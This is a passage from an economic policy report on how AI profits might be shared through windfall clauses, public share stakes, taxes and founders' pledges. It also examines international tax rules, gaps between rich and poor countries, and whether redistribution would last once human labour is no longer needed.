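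Verasight found that support fell only to 64% when it named Sanders as the proposal's backer, with 48% of Republicans still in favour. Support was highest among people under 30, at 81%. Among all adults, 81% supported giving the government power to block risky AI systems, more than supported the share transfer.

Because the survey began on the day Sanders introduced his bill, few respondents can have heard the arguments against it. Answers to this kind of question often change when people hear about the costs, such as losses for pension savers. The poll is good evidence that the idea appeals to people when they first hear it, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular law after a long campaign against it.

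### Promises to share exceptional profits

Companies can also share their gains voluntarily. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise has a low expected cost while nobody knows which company will succeed, but a company that has already succeeded has far less reason to agree.

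The amount depends on a company's profit as a share of world output. The next table shows an example sliding scale from the proposal, with dollar amounts based on world output of about $120 trillion a year.

| Annual profit, as part of world output | In dollars | Part of the profit in this band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
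| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away 1% of the $1,080 billion in the second band and 20% of the $800 billion in the third. That comes to about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profit. Split equally, it would give each person in the world about $21.

Nvidia's profit is already high enough to trigger such a clause, though Anthropic's is not. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year, so it would owe 1% of the amount above $120 billion, or $1.4 billion.

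The scale would collect very little if many companies shared the profits. Twenty companies that earned $100 billion each would pay nothing, although their combined profit would be the same $2 trillion. The thresholds would also rise as AI made the world economy larger. This design makes sense if the aim is to prevent one company from becoming overwhelmingly rich, but it would do little for workers who lose their wages to an industry of large, competing firms.

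O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law would generally allow directors to sign such a clause, because courts let companies give to charity when the gift could plausibly benefit the business. Once signed, the clause could be a binding contract. But someone would need the right to enforce it, and the contract would have to stop the company from moving its profits into a subsidiary that had not signed. The proposal leaves open who should receive the money and who should decide. No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause.

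### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the return for its first investors at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that is now the OpenAI Foundation. In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI removed the cap and replaced the nonprofit's claim to the excess with about 26% of the company's shares.

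Whether the foundation gained from the change depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the caps had limited all other owners to $1 trillion in total, an invented figure. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $260 billion from its shares. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps and only $1.3 trillion from its shares. It would have received the same amount either way if the company were worth about $1.35 trillion.

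The foundation therefore gave up most of its claim in the case that matters most to people worried about inequality from AI. Its warrant for extra shares could restore some of that claim.

The cap was part of a legal agreement and lasted six years. OpenAI renegotiated it with investors and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. A binding promise can therefore disappear if everyone who can enforce it agrees to change it. The nonprofit was meant to benefit all of humanity, but the public had no vote on the change.

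After the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from risks of AI, without a fixed timetable. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. If new investors had reduced its stake to 22% of an $852 billion company, the stake was worth about $187 billion, and $1 billion was about half a percent of that. American law generally requires private foundations, which not all charities are, to spend about 5% of their investments a year. At that rate the foundation would spend more than $9 billion a year.

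The foundation has a financial reason to give money away slowly, because it would have to sell shares to raise cash, and the shares it keeps may become much more valuable. But keeping them would leave it heavily reliant on a single company. The law requires the foundation to use its money for charitable purposes, and the attorneys general can intervene if it doesn't. Within those limits, its board chooses the recipients. Most of the foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board.

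### Giving by Anthropic and its founders

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Each has about $20 billion at the offer price, so the pledges total about $112 billion. That is more than a 5% public stake in Anthropic would be worth, even at the company's fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic also matches some of its employees' donations, at a cost of $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Shareholders bear that cost, while employees choose the charities.

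The founders' pledge is much harder to enforce than a tax. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has already spent money because of it. But when a donor makes a general promise and hasn't yet chosen the causes, nobody is in a good position to sue. The founders' gift becomes irrevocable only when they transfer the shares. Many wealthy donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. A gift to such a fund is final, but the law sets no deadline for passing the money on to people who need it.

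Taxpayers would contribute to this giving without choosing where it goes, because the founders would owe no capital gains tax on the shares they donate. If they sold $112 billion of shares instead, they could owe up to about $27 billion in federal tax, because they paid almost nothing for them. They can also give away their ordinary shares without losing the votes attached to their class F share.

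## How gains are divided between countries

Most of the proposals for public stakes and payments would share AI's gains among Americans, who make up about 4.2% of the world's population. People elsewhere have no vote on American taxes, and most live in countries without a leading AI company. These countries can still gain from AI, mainly by using it, but they also send money abroad and may lose work they used to do for foreign customers.

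The table adds up these effects for an invented country that pays foreign AI companies $1 billion a year.

| Effect on the country | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Value of AI services to people and businesses there | +3,000 |
| Payments to foreign AI companies | −1,000 |
| Returns on AI shares that its pension funds own | +50 |
| A 3% tax on AI companies' local sales | +30 |
| Wages, rent and local taxes from data centres | +100 |
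| Wages and profits from making parts for AI hardware | +200 |
| Lost export work | −1,700 |
| **Net gain** | **+680** |

The country gains overall because its people get services worth three times what they pay. If weak competition let the AI companies charge $2 billion for the same services, the country would be $290 million worse off than without AI. The sales tax helps the country only if the AI companies bear it, since by raising prices 3% they would pass it on to local customers. The loss of exports would be smaller if the people who did that work found other jobs.

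Few countries can rely on the AI supply chain for a share of the gains. Taiwan has TSMC, and the Netherlands has ASML, whose machines TSMC uses to make advanced chips, but such companies take decades to build. Data centres are easier to attract. They bring in property tax and create construction work, but they need few permanent staff and their profits go to their owners.

Foreign ownership matters more as capital's share of income rises. If foreigners own 60% of a country's automated warehouses, which earn $10 billion a year, only $4 billion goes to residents. A 20% tax on the foreigners' share would keep another $1.2 billion in the country. Growiec and colleagues point out that sending profits abroad can make a country more equal. Suppose a worker earns $20,000 and a business owner $60,000, and a foreign AI company then takes half of the owner's income. The worker is no better off, but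 the owner now earns one and a half times as much as the worker instead of three times.

### Export work in India

India sells software and office services to companies worldwide, so it has a lot of export work to lose. Clients are demanding steep price cuts from outsourcing companies such as TCS and Infosys, which increasingly charge for results instead of hours, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). The bank Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027, though the pressure could start to ease within two or three quarters (webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026)). The same cut across all of India's technology exports would move about $9 billion a year from India to its clients, many of them in richer countries.

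Total exports were still growing strongly before that, rising 13% to $264.4 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). As the headline suggests, much of the growth probably went to other businesses, such as foreign companies' own offices in India. IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) reports a forecast of slow growth for the IT companies until March 2028, but attributes it to weak client spending and geopolitical uncertainty as well as AI. So far, AI seems to be lowering the price of this work more than eliminating it.

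### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom's open global investment model would let people and governments everywhere own part of the leading AI companies. One version has a single company and another has several, which is closer to the present situation. Any capable country could host the companies, but his main example is the US.

| Feature | How it would work | Bostrom's reason |
|---|---|---|
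| Wide shareholding | Individuals, funds and foreign governments can buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country | Rival powers could share the profits, so they would have less reason to race or resort to sabotage |
| Share classes | Anyone can buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy some of those with extra votes | Profits can spread more widely than control, and the extra votes reward cooperation |
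| Host-government rules | The government can block unsafe products and demand better security | The company and the government could each stop a dangerous project |
| Commitments | The government promises not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or make foreigners sell | Foreigners will not rely on a share of future profits that the government might take |

A promise from one president may not convince investors, so Bostrom suggests writing it into laws and treaties. The company could also put data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the US broke its word. He also considers giving foreign governments digital keys. If 15 countries each held a key, and the data centres ran only while at least six of them kept sending approval, any ten could shut the data centres down by withholding it, but no country could do so alone.

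Influential shareholders are another safeguard, because politicians and wealthy people who own part of a company have a personal reason to oppose its seizure. Bostrom compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as partners when they invest in countries with weak courts.

Some foreign states, including Singapore, already invest in AI companies. Norway's oil fund holds an average stake of 1.5% in listed companies. The same stake in Anthropic would be worth about $17 billion at the offer price, or nearly $3,000 per Norwegian. Foreign states are less likely to get control than a share of the profits, because the US government can block foreigners from buying a controlling stake and can limit their votes or access to information. Anthropic's listing brought the company closer to Bostrom's model in sharing profits, but not in sharing control.

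### The Gini comparison

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be less unequal than an American government project. He assumes, optimistically, that every American would have an equal stake in the project, and that nobody else would have any.

The Gini coefficient is calculated from a Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of stakes held by everyone in the world, ordered from smallest to largest. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climbs in a straight line to 100%. The area under it, B, is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1.

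$$G = 1-2B = 1-2\times\frac{0.042\times 1}{2} = 0.958$$

This rounds to 0.96. For worldwide share ownership, Bostrom starts from an estimate of 0.889 for global wealth and raises it to perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, because financial assets are more concentrated than wealth as a whole.

That guess is probably too low. The figure for listed shares among Americans alone is above 0.9, and people in poor countries own hardly any. If a fraction h of people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for everyone is:

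$$G = 1-h(1-g)$$

About 58% of American families own shares, so an American figure of 0.9 implies that g is about 0.83. The next table assumes that shareholders worldwide are as unequal as American ones.

| People who own shares, directly or through funds | Gini coefficient for share ownership |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0.90 |
| 46% | 0.92 |
| 24% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.98 |

On this assumption, worldwide ownership is more equal than the national project only if at least about a quarter of humanity owns shares. Public pension and sovereign wealth funds might bring the total that high, but nobody has measured that total well.

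The calculation also assumes that AI shares are distributed like other shares, although early insiders hold far more of them. Anthropic's founders and staff own about a quarter of the company on a fully diluted basis. If a few thousand people kept a quarter of every AI company and everyone else owned the rest in the usual proportions, Bostrom's range would rise to between 0.93 and 0.94.

Bostrom expects taxes and competition to widen the gap in favour of his model. Competition probably would, because lower prices help users in every country. The effect of taxes is less clear. He accepts that most of the tax goes to the country where the company is incorporated. On its own, tax revenue that benefits only Americans has a Gini coefficient of about 0.96.

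A Gini coefficient also doesn't measure how much the poorest people get. Suppose AI profits are $1 trillion a year and the poorest half of the world owns 0.1% of the shares, which gives them about 25 cents each. If an American project instead gave 1% of the same profits to everyone outside the US, each person there would get about $1.30. The poorest half would get about five times as much, even though the project's Gini coefficient would be 0.95, well above Bostrom's range.

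Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but says they might have even less under the realistic alternatives, a purely national project or a company closed to outside investors. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. He also thinks that if AI creates astronomical wealth, a fraction of one percent of a rich country's output, given as foreign aid, could make everyone well off. In that case the donors' generosity would matter more to the poor than who owned the shares.

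### Objections to the model

Founders and early investors would hold a large share of the gains. One critic, who turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, objects that these people increased the risk of a catastrophe and should not become enormously rich as a result. They would profit if advanced AI goes well, but people who never agreed to the risk would also be harmed if it goes badly.

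Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating wealth from people who invested under the existing rules, and that moral praise and blame may be a better way to judge what they did. This reply is stronger against the case for punishing past conduct than against the worry about future incentives, but a government could address incentives separately. For instance, the economist Robin Hanson has proposed extra liability for certain harms caused by AI, which would make companies pay for damage without taking back earlier gains.

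A promise not to impose punitive taxes could also hinder redistribution. Bostrom thinks the promise is compatible with progressive taxation, such as an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Rates approaching 100% would amount to confiscation and break the promise. The extra 10% tax would raise nothing today. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion would need to become 50 times richer before paying any of it. Someone with a gain of $1.5 trillion would owe an extra $50 billion.

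Many policies fall between that tax and confiscation, and investors may not know which of them a government would rule out. Sanders's demand for half of the shares would clearly break the promise, while a higher tax on all company profits would not. But if AI companies came to earn most of a country's profits, a general tax would fall mainly on them. If investors saw a 20% chance that the government would take half of a company, they would pay about 10% less for its shares. Tax brackets announced in advance would therefore serve both investors and the public better than a vague promise.

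Critics also doubt that governments would keep their word. China restricts foreign investment and has a strong hold over its companies, and a future US Congress could repeal a law that protected shareholders. Bostrom answers that this makes his model less likely to happen but no less desirable. He adds that foreigners still buy American government bonds, which suggests that they trust the US to honour its commitments. The bond market is weak evidence, though, because a government that defaults on its debt soon needs to borrow again, whereas seizing one hugely profitable company might pay for itself.

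### Who may tax the profits

Suppose an American developer sells $100 million of AI services to customers in another country from a data centre in Virginia. The US can tax the profit because the company is resident there. The customers' country could claim a right to tax it as the source of the income, but most tax treaties allow this only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office. That country can charge value-added tax on the sales, but its own residents would probably pay most of it.

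Foreign shareholders bear US tax, because the US taxes a company's profits at 21% before the company distributes them. Bostrom gives this as a reason foreign governments might prefer an organisation like Intelsat, which several governments set up by treaty to build a global satellite network. Other countries could then own shares in an AI project whose profits were free of US tax.

Some countries charge a digital services tax on a company's local revenue, wherever it reports its profit. At a rate of 3%, the developer would owe $3 million on its $100 million of sales. That is 6% of its profit if it made $50 million on those sales, but 30% if it made $10 million. It would still owe $3 million if it made a loss.

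The US opposes these taxes. The law firm A&O Shearman lists that opposition and the tariff dispute as part of the background to the international tax deal of January 2026. A small country that sells a lot to the US could easily lose more from American tariffs than it collects from AI companies. According to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, governments have asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, hosts the main tax negotiations.

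Companies can also influence where their profits are reported. An AI developer could transfer the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. If its German subsidiary then had $100 million in revenue, spent $20 million on local costs and paid the low-tax subsidiary $75 million for the right to sell access to the models, only $5 million of profit would remain in Germany. Tax authorities can insist on the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but developers rarely sell the rights to their best models, so there are few comparable sales from which to estimate that price.

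Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. More recent evidence comes from the extra tax details that accounting rules now require American companies to publish. *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026), by the FACT Coalition, a campaign group, concludes that large companies still use havens and often pay more tax abroad than in the US. Paying more abroad doesn't prove that they are shifting profits, because generous American write-offs also reduce what they pay at home. Neither source covers AI developers separately, and a developer that makes losses has little profit to move.

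### The minimum tax and the American exemption

A global minimum tax now limits how much large companies can save in this way. It aims to make groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay 15% in every country where they operate, according to the accounting network PKF's *Pillar Two US Side-by-Side*. Suppose a group makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and equipment, that country can collect the missing $10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

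In January 2026, governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from top-up taxes collected by countries other than the one where the profit arose. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they justified this on the grounds that US law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. RSM reports that the US was the only country whose companies qualified when the OECD announced the deal. If an American AI developer reports $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5% and has no top-up tax, France cannot collect any of the $10 million needed to reach the 15% global minimum.

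Countries can charge a domestic top-up tax on profits that American groups report there, despite the exemption for US multinationals, which governments will reassess by 2029 (Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026)). The US Treasury's position that American companies remain subject only to American minimum taxes, as described in MSCI's *OECD Reaches Agreement On Global Minimum Tax Arrangement* (2026), therefore goes too far. The OECD presents domestic top-up taxes as the way to protect developing countries' revenue.

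Ireland expects the 15% rate under its domestic top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027, or about €900 per resident, and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). It collects so much because many multinationals report large profits there. A country with many AI users would collect nothing from the same tax if developers reported no profit there.

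Critics quoted by the trade site Regfollower say the deal exempts powerful multinationals, costs billions in revenue and shifts momentum for tax reform to the United Nations (UN). Governments are negotiating a UN convention on tax cooperation, and some support requiring countries to renegotiate existing treaties to fit it (Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*). That could give customers' countries more rights to tax AI profits, but only if the countries where AI companies are based agree to change their treaties.

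Without such cooperation, a country that raises its taxes risks driving capital away. If it raises its rate on $100 billion of profit from 20% to 30%, it collects more only if less than a third of the profit leaves. Companies can move reported profits quickly and new data centres within a few years, but they cannot move their customers. This is why countries acting alone are drawn to taxes and levies based on local sales.

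### Whether AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries

AI has spread quickly in developing countries, but only a small share of their people use it. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion users worldwide, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Since those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, roughly one person in eight there uses AI, compared with one in four elsewhere. In some rich countries two-thirds of people use it, while in many poor ones about 5% do. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries.

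Within developing countries, nearly all of the value from AI use comes from a small group of professional jobs. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, measured this for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with data on how people in different countries use Anthropic's models. Their concentration index is close to 1 in developing countries and averages 0.4 to 0.5 in rich ones. AI use also broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. Fan and Nguyen value the time that AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, based on what people would be paid for that time. The figure doesn't show who benefits, since an employer could keep the whole saving.

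An earlier IMF study, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much AI might add to each region's output over ten years. It scaled the productivity gain in each region by how many of its jobs AI could affect, how prepared it was to use AI, and whether it could get the technology. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries, where more people work on farms or do manual jobs.

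| Region | Added output, high case | Added output, low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains in this forecast, but the dollar amounts differ greatly. If output per person is $90,000 in the US and $1,000 in a poor country, the high case adds $4,860 in the US and $27 in the poor country. The ratio of US output per person to the poor country's would rise slightly, from 90 to 1 to about 92 to 1.

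Poor countries do worse if they cannot get the best AI. Cerutti and colleagues also consider a case in which export restrictions and shortages of advanced chips halve the productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. The percentage gain in the US is then more than three times that in low-income countries. Better digital infrastructure, education and regulation narrow the difference but don't close it. If a host government restricted exports of AI, poor countries could therefore lose more than they would get back through foreign shareholdings in AI companies.

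These estimates measure output, which includes profits that go to foreign owners, so residents' incomes could rise by less. The model leaves out unemployment. Its assumptions date from April 2025, and even its high case, in which AI raises American productivity by only 4.3% over the decade, looks cautious given AI's progress since then.

Poor countries could also fall further behind rich ones at first. In the model in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), advanced economies adopt AI early and their growth rises immediately. Emerging and developing economies adopt it later, and until they do, a rising cost of capital holds back their growth. For a government that owes foreigners 60% of its country's annual output, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 0.6% of output a year. That would cancel two-thirds of the gain that Cerutti and colleagues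 expect for low-income countries in their low case. Che and colleagues expect the divergence to be temporary, though it could last a long time, and find that investment in skills and productivity leads to earlier adoption.

None of these estimates covers transformative AI. If machines could do all essential work, countries that had relied on cheap labour would lose their main advantage, and many of them would have few assets to provide income instead. Growiec and colleagues cite the argument that a basic income would then have to be global. Paying everyone in the world $1,000 a year would cost about $8 trillion, or 7% of world output, and no existing institution has the power to collect that money.

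## Whether redistribution would last

A government that adopted any of the schemes for sharing AI's gains could later abandon it, perhaps after most people had lost their wages and had little else to live on.

1. Governments look after ordinary people partly because they need them to pay taxes, to work, and to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials.
2. This need gives people bargaining power. They can strike, refuse orders or overthrow a government that neglects them.
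3. AI could eventually do the work and generate the revenue without them.
4. People would then lose that bargaining power.
5. Votes, laws and goodwill would not keep redistribution going for long on their own.
6. Redistribution would therefore shrink to whatever the people in control chose to give.

The third premise holds only if AI becomes transformative, because people keep some bargaining power as long as essential tasks require them. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise.

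Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their version of the argument on states that depend on oil revenue. Such a state gains little revenue by educating its people, and many oil states have neglected their people. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people in its army and ministries. Competition between countries would also discourage redistribution, since a country that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

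They also suggest judging how far the process has gone by where a state's revenue comes from. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. By this measure, the US federal government, which gets only 7% of its revenue from corporate tax, still depends heavily on people who work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also considers the state's use of force. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make them unnecessary. Nobody would have to plan this, because each company and ministry would have its own ordinary reasons to automate.

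Kulveit and colleagues also argue that redistribution could itself weaken citizens. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes depends on them, and this dependence is reversed when they live on government payments. If every adult relied on a payment of $30,000 a year, a government could punish protesters by stopping theirs. A basic income might therefore make up for lost wages while further reducing citizens' political power.

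In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that rich countries built welfare states to stave off revolution, and that elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

### People who already live on transfers

Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic. Almost every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose work is in little demand, such as the elderly, the disabled and the very poor. Trammell and Ho see no reason why these transfers could not continue indefinitely. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, courts funded by the other rich people's taxes pursue the cheat. Each of the others keeps paying because the courts would pursue them too if they stopped.

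The elderly are a favourable example because much of their support comes from people who work. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and because they would otherwise have to support their own parents. Many also feel that pensioners have earned the money. None of these reasons would apply in the same way to a 30-year-old who had never had a job.

But a pensioner's vote counts as much as a worker's. In a democracy where hardly anyone worked, nearly all voters would receive payments, so they could be in a stronger position than pensioners are today. A party that wanted to cut the payments would have to persuade most people to vote against their own income.

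Foreigners are a useful comparison because most of them neither work nor vote in the country that might help them. Before 2025, foreign aid was about 1% of US federal spending, while Social Security, the state pension and disability scheme, was more than 20%. National feeling explains some of the difference, but a good deal of it is probably because Social Security recipients can vote.

Trammell and Ho's examples are therefore good evidence against the idea that governments support only productive people, but weaker evidence that voters would keep their power. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. Those officials and soldiers are workers, and today's pensioners rely on them to make their votes count. No country has had an automated army, so nobody knows whether elections would still decide who governs if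 one did.

### Oil, autocracy and Norway

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently two oil states can treat their people. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in abject poverty.

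These figures come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats with oil money tend to build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This supports the bargaining argument, since Omanis got hospitals even though they had no vote and paid little tax. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would remain a credible threat to a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. Oman is also a counterexample to the claim in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

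Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that the more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found no such effect. Many oil states may have had weak institutions before they had oil.

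Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profit. If they are right, the danger comes from money that reaches the government without passing through its citizens. When private companies own AI, the profits go to shareholders first. The government would resemble an oil state only if it taxed AI heavily or owned much of it, but generous redistribution would require one or the other.

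Norway's history suggests that a country can avoid the problem if it is democratic before the money arrives. When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and little corruption. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already relatively democratic did not. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also treats Norway as an exception among mineral-rich countries, many of which have a low labour share and a poor democratic record.

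This is encouraging for the US and other established democracies. But Norwegians still work and could go on strike, so their example doesn't show that a democracy could survive once its people were no longer economically necessary.

### Does money already decide American policy?

Rich people could also end redistribution by influencing a democratic government, without replacing it. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compares 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what Americans at different incomes wanted. The government adopted about 18% of changes when a fifth of affluent people supported them, and about 45% when four-fifths did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

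Critics point out that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes their separate influence hard to measure. Omar Bashir showed in 2015 that the statistical model could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those, a small advantage. However, "affluent" in these studies means someone at the 90th percentile of income, such as a well-paid manager, so they are weak evidence about the influence of people with billions of dollars in AI shares.

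The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first large test of AI money in American politics. AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate, spent $79 million on 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards.

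The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher rejected both companies in his victory speech and promised to regulate them.

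The networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

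These results are weaker evidence against the power of money than they look. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of the Republicans might have lost anyway. The two sides' spending also partly cancelled out. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) uses a different total, $72.3 million, of which only $27.9 million came from the side opposed to regulation. The sums were also small compared with the fortunes behind them. One Anthropic founder's shares are worth about 250 times what all the AI super PACs spent.

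AI was also an unusually prominent issue. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Money probably has less influence when voters pay this much attention. It may have more influence over the details of a tax or a payment formula, which few voters follow and election results don't measure.

### How hard each arrangement is to undo

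The schemes for sharing AI's gains differ in how easily a later government could reverse them.

| Arrangement | What it takes to undo it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Annual transfer | A budget vote or a veto | Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016 |
| Constitutional right | An amendment, or courts that stop enforcing it | Illinois's highest court blocked pension cuts in 2015 |
| State fund | A law that lets the government spend the assets | Ireland used over €20 billion of its pension reserve to rescue banks |
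| Individually held shares | A law to seize them, or owners who sell | Argentina took over private pension accounts in 2008 |

Alaska shows how much the legal form can matter. Its constitution bars the legislature from spending the oil fund's principal but doesn't protect the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year.

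A government can also let a transfer shrink relative to the economy without voting to cut it. If a basic income starts at 15% of national income and rises by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10% a year, it will fall to 3.3% of national income after 20 years.

Constitutional rights are harder to remove. Illinois's constitution forbids the state to reduce public employees' pensions, and the state's supreme court enforced that rule even though the pension funds were badly short of money. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The same rules would also make it very hard to create a constitutional right to a basic income.

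Social Security has lasted without strong legal protection. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no contractual right to their benefits, so Congress can cut them with an ordinary law. It has rarely done so, because tens of millions of voters receive them. A program with that many recipients may last longer than one that has stronger legal protection but few recipients.

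A state fund is easier to defend than a promise of future taxes, because the assets already exist and people can see what a government takes. However, the assets are all in one place, so a government in a crisis can spend them quickly. Seizing shares from millions of individual owners would probably cause more anger than spending a state fund, but Argentina's government took over individual pension accounts worth more than $20 billion, promising state pensions in return.

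Individual owners can also lose their shares without having them seized. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and well-connected investors ended up with much of the country's industry. Limits on selling shares could prevent this.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should pass AI taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Workers do have more bargaining power now than they would later. But a later government could repeal the law, so acting early helps only if the law is also hard to undo.

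### Kill switches

Trammell and Ho use a thought experiment to explore an extreme form of control over capital. Each citizen would own valuable equipment, such as robots or part of a data centre, and a device that could direct it, shut it down or destroy it. If the government stopped respecting people's rights, citizens could switch off their machines, much as workers go on strike today. This would restore their bargaining power without making it depend on a court or an official.

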